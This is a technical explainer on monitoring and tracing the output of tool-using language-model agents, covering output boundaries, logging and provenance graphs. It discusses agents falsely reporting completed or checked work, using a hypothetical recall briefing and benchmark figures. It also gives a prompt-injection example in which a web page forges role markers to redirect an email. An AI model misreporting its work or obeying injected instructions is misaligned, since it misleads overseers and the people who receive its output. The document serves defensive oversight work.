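# Monitoring and Tracing the Output of Tool-Using Language Model Agents

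## How a tool-using agent produces text

A tool-using agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a mail program, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Monitoring an agent means checking its text and actions while it works. Tracing means finding out, usually afterwards, how a particular sentence or action came about. Both are harder than with an ordinary chatbot, because an agent produces its text in many pieces and mixes its own wording with material from web pages, files and other programs.

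### Next-token generation

The model behind an agent writes one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of a word. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again with the longer text as its input. The model uses only this text and its parameters, which were fixed by training.

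Because the model picks tokens by probability, its output varies by chance, and in an agent the effects accumulate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero did little to help, because the software that serves the models also introduces small numerical differences. Rerunning an agent is therefore a poor way to find out what it did in an earlier run.

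### The agent loop

A chatbot's model writes an answer and stops, but an agent's model can also write a tool call, which is a structured request with arguments, such as a search with its search terms. The model cannot execute the call itself, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes it and returns the tool result, which is text or data that the model reads but did not write. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of model generation that ends when control passes to the harness or the user.

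The usual starting point for this design is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a handful of worked examples in which a thought, an action and an observation followed one another in plain text. For questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the model could search for an entry and get back its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. In *ReAct*, a thought only adds to the text from which the model generates its next step, and has no effect on the outside world.

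Yao and colleagues found that the model answered 27.4% of these questions correctly with tools and 29.4% when it reasoned without them. In a sample of wrong answers that they checked by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures with tools, so an agent of this sort depends heavily on what its tools return.

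It is less certain that ReAct worked because it alternated thought and action. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, rearranged the worked examples for a text game about household chores. When they put all the thoughts first, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, but Claude Opus's fell from 56.6% to 50%. When they replaced the thoughts with filler unrelated to the task, GPT-4 still did better than with the original examples, but Claude Opus dropped to 30%. For all the models, success depended most on how closely the examples resembled the task. These models are old and the results are mixed, but they are an early reason not to assume that the thought written before an action explains the action. This matters for any monitor that relies on reasoning text.

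The loop itself has lasted. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, describe Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, as ReAct-style agents, and write the loop as a formula:

*H*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*ᵢ ‖ Φ(*θ*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) ‖ *o*ᵢ

Here *H*ᵢ, the history, is everything the model can see before its *i*-th turn. The model then writes reasoning *θ*, a message *m* and tool calls *u*, any of which may be empty. The function Φ puts these into the format the model expects, and ‖ means joining end to end. The tools, not the model, produce the results *o*, which are part of the history from then on.

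Current agents differ from the 2022 version in several ways that affect monitoring. Tool calls now have a fixed, machine-readable form, so a harness can inspect the arguments before executing anything. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is separate from the answer. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it made up between 29% and 68% of everything the models wrote with reasoning switched on. Monitors cannot always read this text. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found it encrypted in the logs that Claude Code and Codex keep on developers' machines.

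Agents no longer take just one action per thought. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which covers 7,581 code changes proposed by GitHub's coding agent, had to allow for several actions and results per thought. A tool call can also launch a subagent, which is another agent with its own task. The subagent's report reaches the main agent as a tool result, even though a language model wrote it.

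Some runs have become long. In logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers, each request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. Half of the requests took no more than two tool calls, while the top one percent took over a hundred. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows a similar spread in working time. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but by January 2026 one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the equivalent figure for October 2025.

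### One sequence, many writers

Before each turn, the harness joins the instructions, the model's earlier text and the tool results into one sequence of tokens. The model did not write most of that sequence. In the median model call that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real use of recent systems, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool results took up the largest share of the accumulated text, and the amount kept growing as the agents worked.

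The harness separates messages with role markers, which are special tokens that show where each message begins and ends and what kind of message it is. OpenAI documents one such scheme in full, the harmony format for its gpt-oss models. It has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model) and tool. The model's messages also have a channel, which is analysis for chain of thought, commentary for most tool calls, and final for the answer to the user.

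In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first notes in a short analysis message that it needs the weather function. It then writes a commentary message addressed to that function, with the city as its argument, and ends with a stop signal that returns control to the harness. The harness calls the function and appends the result, a temperature and sunny conditions, as a message under the function's name. It then opens a new assistant message, which the model continues with the whole sequence as input, including its own earlier reasoning. Other interfaces make similar distinctions between messages. For example, OpenAI's current programming interface lets developers label an assistant message as commentary or as final answer.

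The markers label text but do not isolate it, so a sentence on a web page can affect what the model writes next, much as a sentence from the user can. *GEAR* (2026), a paper on training agents, makes this explicit by treating a run as one flat sequence in which each new token depends on everything before it, including tool results. Its training method therefore has to mask out the tool-result tokens so that the model is not trained on tokens it did not generate. The harmony format ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with tools at the bottom, but it cannot make the model apply that ranking.

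A message's role does not reliably show who wrote it either. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 250,000 sessions and found that harnesses often send automatic reminders, instructions and scheduled prompts under the user role. People wrote 74.8% of the user-role inputs in Claude Code, but only 30.8% in OpenClaw, a harness for everyday errands such as messages and scheduling.

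The sequence also changes during a run. OpenAI advises developers to drop earlier chain of thought once the model has given a final answer. When a history nears the model's length limit, many harnesses replace it with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such replacement in 9.7% of sessions. The model's input late in a run may therefore be quite different from what happened earlier.

### An example: the recall briefing

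Suppose a user asks an agent to brief a colleague by email on a product recall. The run goes as follows.

1. The agent reasons about the request and searches the web for the recall. The search tool returns a list of pages with short extracts.
2. It opens a regulator's notice, source A, which puts the number of recalled units at 12,400.
3. It opens a news article, source B, which reports three injuries.
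4. It writes a file, briefing.md, with three statements: the recall covers 12,400 units (citing A), there have been three injuries (citing B), and the company has paused sales (citing A). Source A contains nothing about sales.
5. It emails the file to the colleague.
6. It tells the user: "I have checked and sent the briefing."

A run covers everything from the user's request until the agent and everything it started have stopped. The transcript is the text of the run in order, from the instructions and reasoning through the tool calls and results to the last message. A trace is the structured record that software keeps of the same run, with identifiers and times.

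If the user had asked a chatbot without tools about the recall, one model would have written the whole reply, and the user would have seen all of it. The reply might have been wrong, but it would have been clear which text to check and that no email had been sent. Using the agent creates three problems.

One problem is deciding which text is the output and when it is finished. The colleague receives briefing.md, and the user receives a seven-word sentence. The search terms in step 1 went to an outside company, and the chain of thought may not have gone to anyone. A streaming monitor, which checks text while the model is generating it, would miss all three statements about the recall if it covered only the final message. The file can be corrected until step 5, when the colleague gets a copy. It can also be unclear when the work has ended. In the Copilot study, people restarted the agent by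 commenting on a finished change.

Another problem is that role markers do not show the provenance of a passage (a continuous stretch of text within an output), meaning its origin and the steps that led to it. The model generated every token of briefing.md, so role markers would label the whole file as the assistant's, even though the figure of 12,400 comes from A and the three injuries come from B. The origin of the statement about sales is harder to determine. It might come from B, from an extract in the search results or from the model's training data, or the model might have made it up. Support is also easy to confuse with influence. A source supports a statement if its content warrants the statement. An input influenced a passage if the passage would have been different without it. A does not support the statement about sales but may well have influenced it, since a model that has just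 read a recall notice is more likely to write that sales have stopped.

The colleague cannot see any of this from the file. Software teams have the same difficulty with code. A coding agent submits its changes as a pull request, which contains the result but does not show which files the agent read or whether it ran the tests. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that one needs the log to find this out. The 635,886 agent sessions it collects from GitHub average 45.6 tool calls each.

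The remaining problem is whether the agent did what it says. Its closing sentence is a self-report that it checked the briefing and sent the message. The company's mail gateway keeps a record that the agent does not control, and this record shows whether the message went out. The claim to have checked the briefing is harder to test. The agent made no tool call between writing the file and sending it, so any check took place in the chain of thought, if at all.

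This last problem grows as agents act more. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Tools that make such changes, for example by editing files or sending email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by package downloads, which count installations rather than individual calls, so the figure better reflects what developers equip agents to do than how often the agents do it. In the recall example, three of the five tool calls read data and two act.

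Most such actions can be undone. Anthropic used its own model to analyze a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible and that a human was involved in some way in 73%. Its example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. The email in step 5 is similar, and the agent sent it before the user had heard anything about the briefing.

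## Deciding where an output begins and ends

Checking or tracing an agent's output requires knowing which text belongs to it and when it is complete. Several events in a run can look like the end: the model stops producing tokens, it hands over control, the agent reports that the task is finished, and later all the actions it started are complete. If a monitor treats one of these events as another, it may check the wrong text or check it too soon.

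### Four endings

A token stream ends when the model stops producing tokens for one request. A turn ends when the model hands control to the harness or the user. These usually coincide, but a length limit can cut the model off mid-sentence, ending the stream before the turn is complete. The task ends when the agent has done what the user asked. The run's effects end when every program and subagent it started has stopped and everything it sent has arrived.

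| What ends | Usual signal | In the recall briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Token stream | End token, stop string or length limit | Six times: after each of the five tool calls and after the last message |
| Turn | A complete tool call, or a complete message to the user | The same six points, if no limit cut the model off |
| Task | A "finish" action or a final answer | The last message claims it, although one statement in the file lacks a source |
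| Effects | Exit of background processes and subagents, delivery of messages | When the mail gateway has delivered the email |

A harness can directly detect the end of a stream or a turn. Whether the task is finished is a judgment, and a "finish" action shows only that the model has judged it finished. The agent's effects can continue after its final answer, for example when a long test it started in the background is still writing files. Finding out when those effects end requires information from outside the model. The operating system reports when a background process exits, and the harness that launched a subagent can detect when it returns.

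### How a model call ends

The model can end its output only by generating a special token. In training, it learned to produce an end token after a finished message, and many formats have another token that closes a tool call. When the model generates one of these tokens, the serving software stops generation and removes the token from the visible text. The software can also stop generation when the output contains a stop string, which is text the developer chose in advance, or when the output reaches a set number of tokens, even if the model hasn't finished.

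The interface then reports the cause in a field called the finish reason or stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for its Claude models. Three mean that Claude finished naturally, called a tool or produced a stop string. Two mean that it reached the developer's maximum length or the model's own. The other two mark a refusal and a pause. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, which documents Amazon's service for running models, lists further values for malformed tool calls, malformed output and intervention by a safety filter.

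A stop reason applies to a single response, so a natural end does not show that the task is done. Claude sometimes returns an empty response with a natural end, typically just after a tool result. According to Anthropic, this can happen when developers add text after each tool result. The history then shows a user turn after every result, and the model ends its turn, following that pattern. A harness that treats any natural end as completion would stop the run there without an answer.

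The last response can also contain only part of what the model wrote. Anthropic's servers can run some tools, such as web search, and by default they pause after ten rounds of tool execution. The harness has to send the partial response back for the model to continue, and the final response then contains only the end of the text. In another case, Claude calls one tool that the server runs and one that the developer runs, and the server waits for the developer's result before running its own tool. The only sign that the server's tool hasn't run yet is that its result is missing.

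Simple harnesses overlook such cases. One of Anthropic's sample loops treats every response without a tool call as final, so it would return truncated, paused and refused responses as finished answers, though fuller examples in the same guide handle them separately. A length limit can also cut off a tool call partway. In step 4 of the recall run, it could end the file-writing call after the second statement. Anthropic advises repeating the request with a higher limit. If the harness instead repaired the incomplete call and ran it, briefing.md would look complete but lack its third statement.

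When an interface streams its output, the stop reason arrives only near the end, so a streaming monitor has to evaluate or withhold text before it can detect whether the text is complete.

### When the model writes the tool result itself

Besides shortening the output, a missing boundary in early text-format agents could lead the model to invent a tool's result. In ReAct's plain-text format, the worked examples followed each action with the word "Observation" and a result, so the model's likeliest continuation after an action was "Observation" and a plausible result. Next-token generation doesn't make a model wait for a tool, so a harness for such an agent needed "Observation" as a stop string. The harness halted the model there, executed the action, inserted the real result and let the model continue.

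Without the stop string, the model could write the tool's result itself and reason from it. For example, it could write the command to open the regulator's notice, invent a notice about 15,000 units, and put that number in the briefing. The transcript would look normal, even though the regulator's website had received no request. Yao and colleagues even trained some smaller models to do this, fine-tuning them on 3,000 successful runs to generate the whole sequence, including the observations. Later training methods avoid this by masking tool results out of the training loss.

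Stop strings are also fragile because they depend on exact wording. If a model writes "Result" instead of "Observation", the output continues when it should stop, while a laboratory report with the heading "Observation" gets cut short.

Structured message formats reduce the problem by keeping tool results in separate messages. If the model invents a result anyway, the invented result appears in a message that the harness has labeled as the model's. The model can still falsely claim in prose that it ran a search and describe what it found, so confirming that a tool ran requires the harness's record of executed calls.

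A web page returned by a tool may contain text that resembles a role marker. Suppose news article B includes the characters that close a tool message and open a user message, followed by an instruction to send the briefing to another address. If the harness joins all the text before converting it into tokens, those characters can become real role markers, and the rest of the article will appear to come from the user. A harness can avoid this by converting tool results separately, so that the same characters become ordinary tokens. The model may still respond to them as if a new message had begun.

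A program that splits a saved transcript by searching for marker text would also put the boundary in the wrong place here. It is safer to save each message as a separate item when the harness creates or receives it.

### Stopping too early and failing to stop

An agent may misjudge whether its work is done even when every boundary is in the right place. Some *ReAct* runs kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, so Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps for question answering and five for fact-checking. More steps did not improve the results.

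*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines both errors as conditions that software can test on a recorded run. A "termination miss" is

∃ *n*_f ∈ *N*_output : |*N*_post| > 0 ∧ continued(*n*_f, *N*_post)

In words, there is a final output *n*_f, the agent took at least one step after it (*N*_post is the set of such steps), and a judging function finds that these steps continued the work. Premature termination is

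¬goalMet(*output*_last, endReq(*H*))

meaning that the last output does not meet the end requirements for the run *H*. The second condition is harder to test, because someone has to know what the requirements were. A termination miss also moves the boundary of the output. If an agent summarizes its work and then edits the file again, the summary describes a version that no longer exists.

How common the two errors are depends on the agents and on the limits they work under. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts failures in systems of several cooperating agents into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. Its data cover 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks, and its annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The reported figures are 12.4% for agents that did not recognize when to stop, 6.2% for agents that stopped too early, and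 15.7% for needless repetitions of a step. These appear to be shares of all failures, not of runs, since the figures for the 14 types add up to about 100%.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) counts failures by run in the same data. At least one failure occurred in 75.3% of runs, and 55.2% had a failure from the group that includes premature termination. That group also covers missing and faulty checks, so the share of runs that stopped early must be lower, possibly much lower.

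The MAST runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Later taxonomies have found gaps in MAST's list of failure types. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each hold private information. One of its failure types is a specific form of stopping early, in which an agent submits its result while a request is still outstanding.

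In recent tests with a generous action limit, most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped early. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which a patient needs help with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agent could take up to 150 actions and ended the case by calling a finish tool. In 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs, it called the tool with required work still open, while 219 runs reached the limit. Nearly all the agents that finished early had done some of the work. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 were wrong, although the first two reviewers agreed only moderately on which summaries made such a claim.

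These agents seem to have stopped mainly because they had not found the remaining steps. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other.

Longer tasks make early stopping more likely. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing length. Among failed final answers, the share given with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused rose from 2.4% on the shortest tasks to 54.0% on the longest. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 pages but gave a final answer after completing 11 and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. The harness sent a neutral request for confirmation, and the model gave another final answer without doing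 any more work.

The harness greatly affects how often an agent succeeds. On 50 of the finance tasks, the same model succeeded in 18% of runs under the study's main harness and 84% under Codex. The tool interface, the route to the model and the handling of history all changed together, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the difference.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It gave 17 models 46 technical tasks with a limit of 90 minutes each, and graded the files and programs left at the end instead of the last message. It reports that 79% of unresolved runs were still working when time ran out and 19% stopped early. (This breakdown covers 660 runs, although 782 runs less 50 passes leaves 732.) The limits probably explain much of the contrast with *BABA-Bench*, where 13 of the 14 models used fewer than 100 of their 150 actions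 on average. Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* lasted an average of 88.9 minutes. An operator who sees few timeouts therefore has reason to suspect early stopping, and when many runs time out, the last message may not be a finished answer.

### Compaction and resumed runs

A long run may also undergo compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. The run continues, but the model's next input starts with the summary. Anyone who saves only the last input gets a model's paraphrase of the earlier history instead of the original tool results.

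Such a summary can introduce errors that later look like source material. If compaction happened between steps 3 and 4 of the recall run, the summary might wrongly list "12,400 units, sales paused" under source A. The agent would then cite A for the sales statement, and the citation would be consistent with everything still in its context.

Liu and colleagues studied steps that needed the result of an earlier step. The agent's work passed its first check 84.5% of the time when that result was still in the history and 77.2% when compaction had removed it. Later attempts narrowed the gap to about two percentage points but took twice as many extra checks. The two groups of steps may have differed in difficulty, so compaction may not explain the whole gap. The gap ranged from almost nothing in the research tasks to about 20 points in the document tasks.

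When work resumes after a break, the user's request is a workable basis for deciding whether it belongs to the old run or a new one. If a harness crashes and picks up the same request again, the run continues. If the user comes back the next day and asks for a correction, a new run begins, with links to the earlier run and to the version of the output being revised.

Software does not always track where an output begins and ends automatically. For some tools, Anthropic's servers keep the run's files in a container, a separate working environment with its own identifier. If the harness continues a paused response without sending that identifier, the server starts a new container and the earlier files are lost. According to Anthropic's *stop reasons*, a guide for developers who run whole agents, the stop reason is empty if an error occurred before the first request or if the software replayed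 a result from a cached session. An empty value can therefore accompany a complete answer from an earlier session.

### Fixing what to check and when to close it

The output to check is whatever leaves the run and reaches someone or changes something. Interfaces present the last message as the result, but checking only that message can miss other output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, treats the final response as one of many artifacts of a run, along with tool calls, retrieved documents, memory and messages between agents. Most of these artifacts are evidence about how the agent worked. The following procedure identifies the output.

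1. List everyone and everything that receives something from the run, including outside services, code repositories and databases.
2. For each recipient, name the exact object: a message with its attachments, a commit (a saved set of changes to code), or a changed record. If the agent edited an existing file, keep both the change and the resulting file, since the agent did not write the rest.
3. Take the object from the point of delivery and not from the agent's working folder. Store a hash of it, which is a short value computed from the contents that shows whether two versions are identical.
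4. If a message came in several responses because of pauses or length limits, join them in order and check the seams for missing or repeated words.
5. Treat the agent's closing message as a separate output, because it makes its own claims about the work.

A closing rule determines when the output is complete. The last response must have ended without truncation, a pause or a refusal. Every tool call must have a result, and every request to another agent must have an answer. All subagents and background processes must have exited. Every item the user asked for must be present, and a record must show that the delivered version's hash matches the stored one. Any later change creates a new version that needs its own check.

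The agent can propose that these conditions hold, but other software should decide whether they do. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a rule of this kind. Before the run, a trusted list specifies the claims the answer must contain. During the run, software stores a receipt for each tool result. To stop, the agent must submit a certificate that links each claim to receipts and names any calculation it used. A program checks that no claim is missing, that the receipts are genuine and cover the right subject and period, and that repeating the calculation gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent must continue.

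Liu started 66 runs under each method from a deliberately incomplete state. None ended early without support under the certificate rule, compared with 40 under an existing controller. When runs that started from a complete state are included, 97 of 132 ended with a supported answer under the rule and 92 under the controller. A language model that judged the whole transcript did worse than the rule on both kinds of run, letting 18 incomplete runs end and keeping 21 of 66 complete ones going. The certificate rule required about one more decision per run than the controller.

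The tasks were synthetic, and a program could recompute their answers. For a written briefing, someone has to decide which claims to require, and checking a free-form sentence against its source is harder than recomputing a sum. The certificate also covers only the recorded run, so it cannot show that an email arrived.

In the recall example, the output to check is briefing.md as emailed, along with the email's text and recipient address. Its content becomes final at step 5, so the content check has to happen between steps 4 and 5, while the harness can still stop the email. A rule requiring every statement to appear in a source would have caught the sales statement at that point. Delivery can be confirmed only after the gateway has handled the message.

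Suppose the agent noticed the mistake after step 5 and deleted the sales statement from briefing.md before writing to the user. A checker that opened the file in the agent's folder would find nothing wrong, but the colleague would still have the version with the unsupported statement.

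## Choosing what to record during a run

The harness has to save most of the evidence about a run while it is happening. A regulator can change its web page the next day, a provider can retire the model, and the agent can overwrite the file it sent. Whoever sets up the harness should therefore decide what to record before the run, starting from the questions someone may later ask about the output.

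### From questions to fields

| Question about the recall briefing | What the harness should save |
|---|---|
| Which system produced it? | Exact model version, sampling settings, instructions, tool definitions and harness version |
| What could the model see when it wrote the sales statement? | The full input to each model call, in order, including any summaries from compaction |
| What did the agent try to do? | Every tool call with all its arguments, its start and end times, and any error |
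| What did it get back? | Every tool result as the model received it, and for web pages a snapshot, the address and the retrieval time |
| Who allowed the email? | The person or rule that approved it, the time, and the exact text and recipient they approved |
| Which version did the colleague get? | Each version of briefing.md with its hash, and the mail gateway's identifier for the message |
| Did another agent do part of the work? | An identifier for each subagent, the call that launched it, its task and its report |

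Some shortcuts make these fields much less useful. If a log entry contains only the name of the mail tool and the word "success", it shows that the agent sent an email but not to whom. A web address is a poor substitute for a snapshot because the page can change. If, a week later, the regulator raised its figure to 14,000 units, a reviewer who opened the notice then would think the agent had misread it. The snapshot and the tool result are both worth keeping, since a harness may shorten a page or convert it to plain text before the model reads it. A model name may not identify the exact model used, because some names are aliases that a provider later points at a newer model.

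### A flat log, a trace or a graph

The simplest format is a flat log, which lists events in the order they happened. It is easy to write, but the reader has to work out how the events are connected. As Wang and colleagues point out in their survey, a log can show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email without showing whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

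OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, organizes the record into spans. A span is a timed operation with a name, attributes and usually a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model. In the recall run, one span would cover the whole agent, and each of the six model calls and five tool calls would have its own span beneath it. A subagent's span can sit under the span of the call that launched it.

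According to Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry data and automatically fills in the conversation identifier, model and tool name. Those attributes only identify an operation, so an operator still has to check that its arguments and results are recorded.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for language models are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that OpenTelemetry stopped issuing a separate event for each message because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect. Message text now goes on the span or into one event with the details of the model call. Version 1.37, which made this change, also renamed the attribute for the model's provider, and later releases added tool definitions, retrieval spans and counts of reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry tells existing software not to switch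 to the newer conventions by default, so two tools in one company may use different names for the same thing. Saving the version of the conventions with each trace avoids confusion later.

A trace shows which operation ran inside which. In the recall run, the spans for opening source A, opening source B and writing the file would all be at the same level, so the trace would not connect the figure of 12,400 to source A.

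A provenance graph can make that connection. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general model for such graphs, PROV, in 2013. PROV's nodes are entities, such as documents; activities, such as searches; and agents, which in the model's broader sense are people, organizations or programs with some responsibility for what happened. Links between nodes record, for example, that an activity used an entity or generated a new one. PROV can express that the writing step used notice A and generated briefing.md, but it has no link for whether A's content supports a statement in the file.

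An operator can use more than one format. The harness can write an OpenTelemetry trace during the run, and other software can build a graph from it afterwards if the trace contains the necessary fields.

### Nine relations between artifacts and occurrences

Wang and colleagues extend PROV for language model agents. Their graph separates artifacts, such as web pages, tool results and claims, from occurrences, such as tool calls and reasoning steps. An artifact has content that one can compare with other content, while an occurrence has an actor and a time interval. A flat log often puts a tool call and its result in one entry, so building the graph means splitting that entry into two linked nodes.

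The links are of nine kinds:

| Relation | When it holds | How one establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an artifact to a step | Harness records |
| Generate | A step produced an artifact | Harness records |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Harness records, or matching versions afterwards |
| Derive | One artifact's content is a transformation of another's | Comparing the contents, or the agent's word |
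| Trigger | An artifact or step caused another step to happen at all | Harness records for automatic steps, otherwise reruns |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an artifact or earlier step | Reruns with the input changed, or tracking of information flow |
| Support | An artifact's content warrants a claim or justifies an action | Reading both, or the agent's word |
| Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true of the same time | Reading both, or the agent's word |
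| Invalidate | Later information with enough authority makes an earlier claim, plan or stored memory unusable | Reading both and weighing their authority and dates, or the agent's word |

The scheme's main purpose is to distinguish support from influence. A regulator's notice supports the figure of 12,400 even if no agent has ever opened the notice. Trigger and Depend-on describe influence, and can hold even when the content is false.

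Use is weaker than Derive or Support. If the harness gives the model ten passages, the model has used all ten in this sense, though its answer may depend on only one. Derive can hold without Support. If the agent had read "12,400" in notice A and written "14,200", the number would derive from A, but A would not support it. Wang and colleagues leave out a relation for "came after" because an email sent after the agent opened a page may have nothing to do with the page.

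The support relation is the hardest to apply consistently. Someone has to decide in advance how strongly a source must back a claim, because two reviewers with different thresholds will draw different graphs from the same run.

The list of nine relations is a design choice, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have proved it minimal. They accept that a single "influence" link with a compulsory label for its kind would hold the same information, but they prefer separate relations because a program that does not recognize the label might drop it. They leave open whether to add a relation between an action and the policy that permitted it. This omission matters because approvals are among the first things an auditor will look for, and the current scheme can express them only indirectly.

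### Recorded, inferred and declared links

Each link is also recorded, inferred or declared, depending on where it comes from. Recorded links, which Wang and colleagues call "instrumented", come from the software running the agent, and anyone with the log can reproduce them. Inferred links come from a person, a model or a later experiment. Declared links come from the agent, for instance when it cites a source, and are the weakest. Use and Generate links are always recorded, and Depend-on links are always inferred. Support links can be inferred or declared, but not recorded.

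A model's chain of thought is worth saving where the interface provides it, but it belongs with the declared material. For example, if the chain of thought includes a statement that a number came from notice A, the link between the number and the notice is declared.

The main links for the recall briefing are as follows.

| From | Relation | To | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trigger | First model turn | Recorded |
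| Opening the regulator's page | Generate | Notice A | Recorded |
| Opening the news page | Generate | Article B | Recorded |
| Turn that wrote the briefing | Use | Request, search results, A and B | Recorded |
| Turn that wrote the briefing | Generate | Text of the briefing | Recorded |
| Notice A | Derive | "12,400 units" | Inferred, by comparing the two |
| Notice A | Support | "12,400 units" | Declared by the citation, and inferred once a reviewer agrees |
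| Article B | Support | "Three injuries" | Declared by the citation, and inferred once a reviewer agrees |
| Notice A | Support | "Sales paused" | Declared only |
| Turn that wrote the briefing | Depend-on | Notice A | Inferred, if reruns without A come out differently |
| Sending the email | Use | briefing.md | Recorded |
| User's request | Support | Sending the email | Inferred, by reading the request |

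The harness records the briefing as one text, so dividing it into three statements requires judgment. The graph also has no recorded step for the check the agent mentions in its last message.

The sales statement shows why origin matters. Wang and colleagues define a citation error for a document *d* and a claim *c* as

cited(*d*, *c*) ∧ ¬supported(*d*, *c*)

where "cited" means that a declared Support link exists and "supported" means that an inferred one does. Notice A and the sales statement meet this condition. If the graph stored both kinds of link as plain "Support", the error would be impossible to express. Checking whether a source really supports a claim requires separate tests, but the record has to leave room for their results.

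The origin label also matters when software reduces the graph to its evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that removes the links about execution and adds "support candidates" wherever content could have flowed from an artifact to a claim. Article B and the search results would become candidates for the sales statement, because the model had them in its input when it wrote the briefing. Notice A would not become a candidate, because its citation already counts as a Support link. A reader who ignored the origins would then see A as the statement's only established source, even though A contains nothing about sales.

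### What the survey found

Wang and colleagues used this scheme to review 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards. None of the 25 benchmarks they cataloged tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results to claims, actions and recovery from errors. Benchmarks for answering questions from retrieved documents label the evidence but include no tool use, while security benchmarks include tool calls but do not label which evidence supports which claim. They also grouped the benchmarks into six families, and no family earned the top rating for provenance relations or recovery. Each rating is the best achieved by any benchmark in the family, so the typical benchmark covers even less.

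The systems in the survey have similar gaps. Tools that check claims mostly cover retrieved documents and final answers, while tools that enforce safety rules track arguments and permissions but often don't check whether evidence supports a claim. This finding is less certain than the one about benchmarks, because the survey's table lists only each system's main purpose and may omit other functions.

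There is also no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is. The missing part was never recorded, so a test would need a second harness that records everything for comparison.

The survey's corpus limits what we can conclude from it. The search started from 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions, without a database search. The survey team screened and coded the works together, with no independent second coder and no measure of agreement. Preprints are concentrated in runtime enforcement, information flow and monitoring, where the survey finds its most pronounced gaps. The search could also easily have missed commercial monitoring products that have no paper. The survey is therefore good evidence that published research has not combined these pieces, but weaker evidence that nobody has.

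### How much detail to keep

Wang and colleagues advise operators who must later explain an agent's actions to an auditor to log each step rather than every token. Token-level logs cannot show whether a source supports a claim or whether an input changed an action. The money for token-level logging is better spent on the ability to rerun steps with altered inputs and on a clear procedure for human reviewers.

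The survey also states that tool-using agents need provenance for individual arguments. A harness can follow both recommendations by saving complete arguments with every call and separately tracking where the sensitive ones came from. In the recall run, tracking the source of the recipient's address is more important than tracking the source of the search terms.

The survey discusses storage without giving figures, but the developer logs described in the first section allow a rough estimate. At about four bytes per token, saving the whole sequence for the median model call takes around 480 kilobytes. Saving only the new text takes about 4 kilobytes, less than one percent as much. To avoid saving the same text repeatedly, the harness can store each message once and keep an ordered list of the messages the model saw in each call. This works only if the list reflects compaction and any reasoning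 the harness removed. Otherwise, the input rebuilt from the list would differ from what the model saw.

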